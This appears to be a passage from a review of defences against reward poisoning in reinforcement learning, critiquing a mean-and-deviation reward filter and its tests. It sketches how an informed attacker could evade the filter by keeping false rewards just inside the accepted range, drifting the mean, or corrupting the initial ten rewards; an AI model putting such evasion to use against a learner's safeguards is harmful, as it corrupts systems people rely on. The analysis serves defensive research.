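The filter starts by calculating the mean and standard deviation of ten rewards, which are assumed to be clean. It then clips each new reward to the range from −2 to 2. If the clipped reward is more than χ standard deviations from the mean, the learner discards the whole record. Otherwise, it uses the reward and updates the mean and standard deviation. The filter takes very little computing time and does not require repeated visits to the same state.

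The simulated attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm. Whenever the learner is doing well, the attacker either reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it. Tashman and Cherkaoui tested the filter against the sign reversal, averaging over ten runs. The learner settled on a poor policy without the filter. Adding the filter made the data rate higher and more stable, and a strict limit of χ = 1 worked well.

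This is encouraging, but sign reversal is easy to detect. If honest rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reversed reward of −1.5 is 15 standard deviations from the mean. A reward shrunk by a tenth, to 1.35, is less than one standard deviation from the mean and passes even the strict filter. In the tests without a defence, shrinking did more damage than reversal at one attack setting, so it would have been a useful test of the filter.

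The attacker also showed no knowledge of the filter. An informed attacker could keep each false reward just inside the accepted range. Since accepted rewards update the mean, a series of these false rewards could gradually shift the range. Corrupting the first ten rewards would give the filter a false starting point.

The filter can also reject uncorrupted rewards. It compares each reward with one overall mean, so the reward for an unusually good action may look like an outlier. If uncorrupted rewards follow a normal distribution, χ = 1 initially rejects about 32 per cent of them, and χ = 2 about 5 per cent. Recomputing the standard deviation from only the accepted rewards then narrows the accepted range further.

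Nika and colleagues come closer to testing an informed attacker, since they supported their analysis of the repeated game described earlier with experiments in three environments. But their defender receives the true scores, which an online learner would not have.
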